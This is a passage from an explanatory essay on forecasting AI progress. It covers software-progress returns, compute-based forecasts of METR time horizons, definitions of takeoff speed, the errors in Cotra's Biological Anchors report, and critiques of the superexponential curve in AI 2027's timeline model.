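With tenfold software progress, the observed gain is already above the threshold. The change to the slope works in the opposite direction. It comes from Ho and colleagues, who found a slope about a quarter lower within single model families than across all models. The last row uses Redwood Research's guess at how much labour contributes to research.

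An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19% per point, above the original threshold.

All these versions assume that research effort from AI adds to progress in the same way as effort from people. This assumption lets forecasters use the historical record, but there is some evidence against it. METR let AI agents spend increasing amounts of money on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. If that pattern holds for AI research in general, a huge number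 of AI researchers would achieve less than forecasters would predict from an r measured on human research.

In a note on the paper, METR (2026) published the comments of two of the nine economists, who call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They find none of the arguments for a bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Forecasting without a value for effective compute

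Whitfill and colleagues found a way to forecast that needs much less measurement. They wanted to know how a slowdown in chip purchases would affect METR's time horizon, and started from

time horizon = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and F is an unknown function. They don't need to know the level of A in any year or the method against which to measure it. What matters is s, the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%:

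growth rate of horizon = s × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

They then assume that software progress depends only on the compute available for experiments. In steady growth, A grows r times as fast as that compute. If experiments and final training runs keep constant shares of a company's chips, both grow at the same rate, and the equation becomes

growth rate of horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

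Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's research compute each grew at a fairly steady rate. Dividing the horizon's growth rate by that of compute gives s × (1 + r) without a separate estimate of software progress. If compute growth then falls by half, horizon growth does too.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the years of slower compute growth.

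The method still works if software gains depend on scale, as long as they grow as a power of training compute. Such gains would change the constant of proportionality, but the horizon's growth would remain proportional to compute growth. The disputes about reference methods and about whether progress is threefold or tenfold therefore don't affect the method's forecast.

The shape of F still matters, because a constant s in the past is useful only if s stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which training compute varies but the methods hardly do. With compute and horizon on logarithmic scales, straight lines with a shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The trend flattened slightly at the top. When the forecasters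 used a curve that flattens similarly, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

They acknowledge that their most influential assumption is that compute is the only input to software research. Under that assumption, AI researchers can't set off an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, so the method rules out from the start what the r models try to predict. Adding AI staff to the equation could make a large difference, but adding human staff makes little. With human staff included, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%.

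Recent data suggest that something besides total compute now matters. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up although the growth of its training compute had not. Under the proportional rule, progress would not have sped up unless compute for experiments had grown faster. Horizons have also grown faster than the old trend. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. With a doubling every seven months, horizons would have reached a 40-hour working week in early 2028, yet press reports from November 2026 already credit GPT-6 Astra with a horizon of about that length. The forecast remains useful for estimating how much a shortage of chips would slow progress if everything else stayed the same.

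### When a takeoff starts and ends

Forecasters who agree on the course of events can still disagree about the speed of takeoff, because they measure different periods. In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise.

Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 20% and 32% in successive years, and then by 100%. Output doubles over the first four years before it doubles in a single year, so takeoff is slow. If growth in the fourth year is 30% instead of 32%, output rises only 1.97-fold over the four years and takeoff is fast, though few people would prepare differently for these two futures.

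Davidson measures takeoff by the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, which can give a different result from Christiano's test. AI might make that progress in two years while factories, laws and habits hold output back for another ten. That would be a two-year takeoff by Davidson's measure but could be a slow one by Christiano's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a more extreme case, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms and other work that a computer can check, but not at most of what the economy pays for.

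Some researchers would drop the term "takeoff speed" because they see no reason to consider the futures on either side of an arbitrary line separately. They also think that people who hear "slow takeoff" may assume the public will recognise the risks in time, or that alignment will be easier, although neither follows from the definition. They would rather forecast when AI will pass particular milestones, or how far apart those milestones will be. Their examples are the automation of coding, of all AI research and of nearly the whole economy, and a thousandfold increase in civilisation's energy use.

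Others reply that whether AI improves smoothly or in sudden jumps has been one of the main disagreements in AI safety for about ten years, and that a list of dates can distract people from arguing about the causes. But milestones make the question about jumps more precise, since a jump is a short interval between two of them.

Milestones need definitions that forecasters share. Davidson and Houlden tried to compare their results with *AI 2027*, which gave a median of eight months between an AI that codes as well as the best humans and a "superintelligent AI researcher". To estimate how much progress that is, they first treated it as a 100-million-fold improvement in rank among researchers. They converted that improvement into six orders of magnitude of effective compute, using another researcher's guess, and then converted the compute into six years of progress at the recent pace. They concluded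 that their model gave about a 20% chance of progress faster than in *AI 2027*. If the guess had been three orders of magnitude, the same eight months would have contained three years of progress instead of six, and the two forecasts would have looked much closer.

The same difficulty affects forecasts that people have already made. In a 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave an 8% chance. To judge these forecasts, somebody will have to measure the growth of effective compute in a way that both groups accept.

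### What went wrong in Biological Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of 2053 for transformative AI. Davidson's later version, which added self-improvement, moved the median to 2043. In its 2026 review, the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that most of Cotra's reasoning held up. AI did improve mainly through more compute, and her estimates of how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper were close. But the review concludes that her date is no longer plausible, and it attributes most of the error to her estimate of software progress.

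John Crox made this comparison in a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Compute for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had expected software efficiency to improve by only 30% a year. If transformative AI needed ten orders of magnitude more effective compute, and training compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, reaching it would take 15 years at Cotra's rate of software progress and under ten at the newer rate.

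Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study, in which the compute needed to match the image-recognition network AlexNet halved every 16 months. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers had already found most of the savings on this easy target, and progress on harder targets was much faster.

The study's halving time of 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, more than twice Cotra's figure of 30%. She had lengthened the halving time, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a task nobody has yet trained a model to do. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and threefold a year, and the choice of study accounts for the rest. Cotra had also warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any of the other three main parts.

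Davidson and Houlden instead use the same 16-month figure as a rough guide to progress when compute isn't growing, and they cut r from 3 to 1.7 because of it. The figure could still be about right for that case, even if it was misleading for a period when compute grew rapidly.

The review's diagnosis also depends on a disputed measurement. Even the low end of the 95% interval around the threefold figure, 1.5-fold a year, is faster than Cotra's 30%, so it is fairly safe to say that her rate was too low. It is less certain that her date was wrong, because transformative AI has not arrived and the review judges her forecast against newer ones. Cotra herself had moved her date to 2040 by 2022.

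### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* includes a model of when AI would be able to replace a company's programmers. A computational physicist went through the model's code and wrote a long critique. One of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's time horizons. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in early 2025, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. One of the two main forecasters chose six weeks as the horizon the AI would need, and the other chose ten years.

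The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. After n doublings, the time that has passed is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, this approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon near the end of 2028, whatever horizon it starts from. The physicist pointed out that the curve would still give a date before the end of 2029 if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the required horizon a trillion years. Another reader changed the starting point in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026.

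The next table shows how much depends on the 10%. It uses 167 working hours per month and 2,000 per year, and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

| Reduction in each doubling time | Months until a six-week horizon | Months until a ten-year horizon | Months until an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

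The disagreement between six weeks and ten years moves the date by 28 months without any reduction, but by only eight months with the 10% reduction. The reduction therefore makes one of the least certain judgements in the model matter much less, yet the original model treated the 10% as exactly known.

A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can still be a fair approximation over a few years, and the model switched to another method once the AI passed the required horizon. The physicist objected that the forecasters had little reason to choose this curve over the many others that rise faster than an exponential. The forecasters argued, for example, that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because long projects need few extra skills. The physicist suspected the opposite for AI, since it has far fewer worked examples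 of year-long projects to learn from.

The forecasters also noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. But a shrinking delay would mean that the true trend is slower than release dates suggest, because older models were finished longer before their release. One forecaster agreed to remove this argument, and a later version of the model gave the 10% a range.

Another critic objected that the model counts the same evidence twice. It includes both shrinking doubling times and a separate term for the help AI gives researchers, and the recent speed-up in METR's data could support either one. The critic thought these two terms almost entirely determined the headline result. The forecasters replied that the terms describe different things, because time horizons might double faster and faster even if AI gave researchers no help. They added that many of their simulations contain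 no explosion and that a tenth put superintelligence after 2100.

Their more general defence was that forecasts of advanced AI matter, and that nobody can make one without guessing several quantities. Publishing the guesses lets others inspect them, while a forecaster who gives only a date and a vague justification keeps them hidden. The critiques support this argument, since the published code allowed readers to find the infinite point and measure its effect.

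A published guess can still be imprecise. One objector accepted that people should state probabilities about unprecedented events but thought the forecasters had no basis for exact medians. If someone hesitates between 40 and 50 with no reason to prefer either, an honest report gives both. The forecasters agreed that they couldn't pin down the parameters but still thought the model was useful for thinking about the problem. A forecaster can publish the model and also follow the objector's advice. With reductions of 5% and 15%, the ten-year horizon arrives after 51 and 28 months, and a reader who sees both results can tell that the 23-month difference comes from a number nobody has measured.
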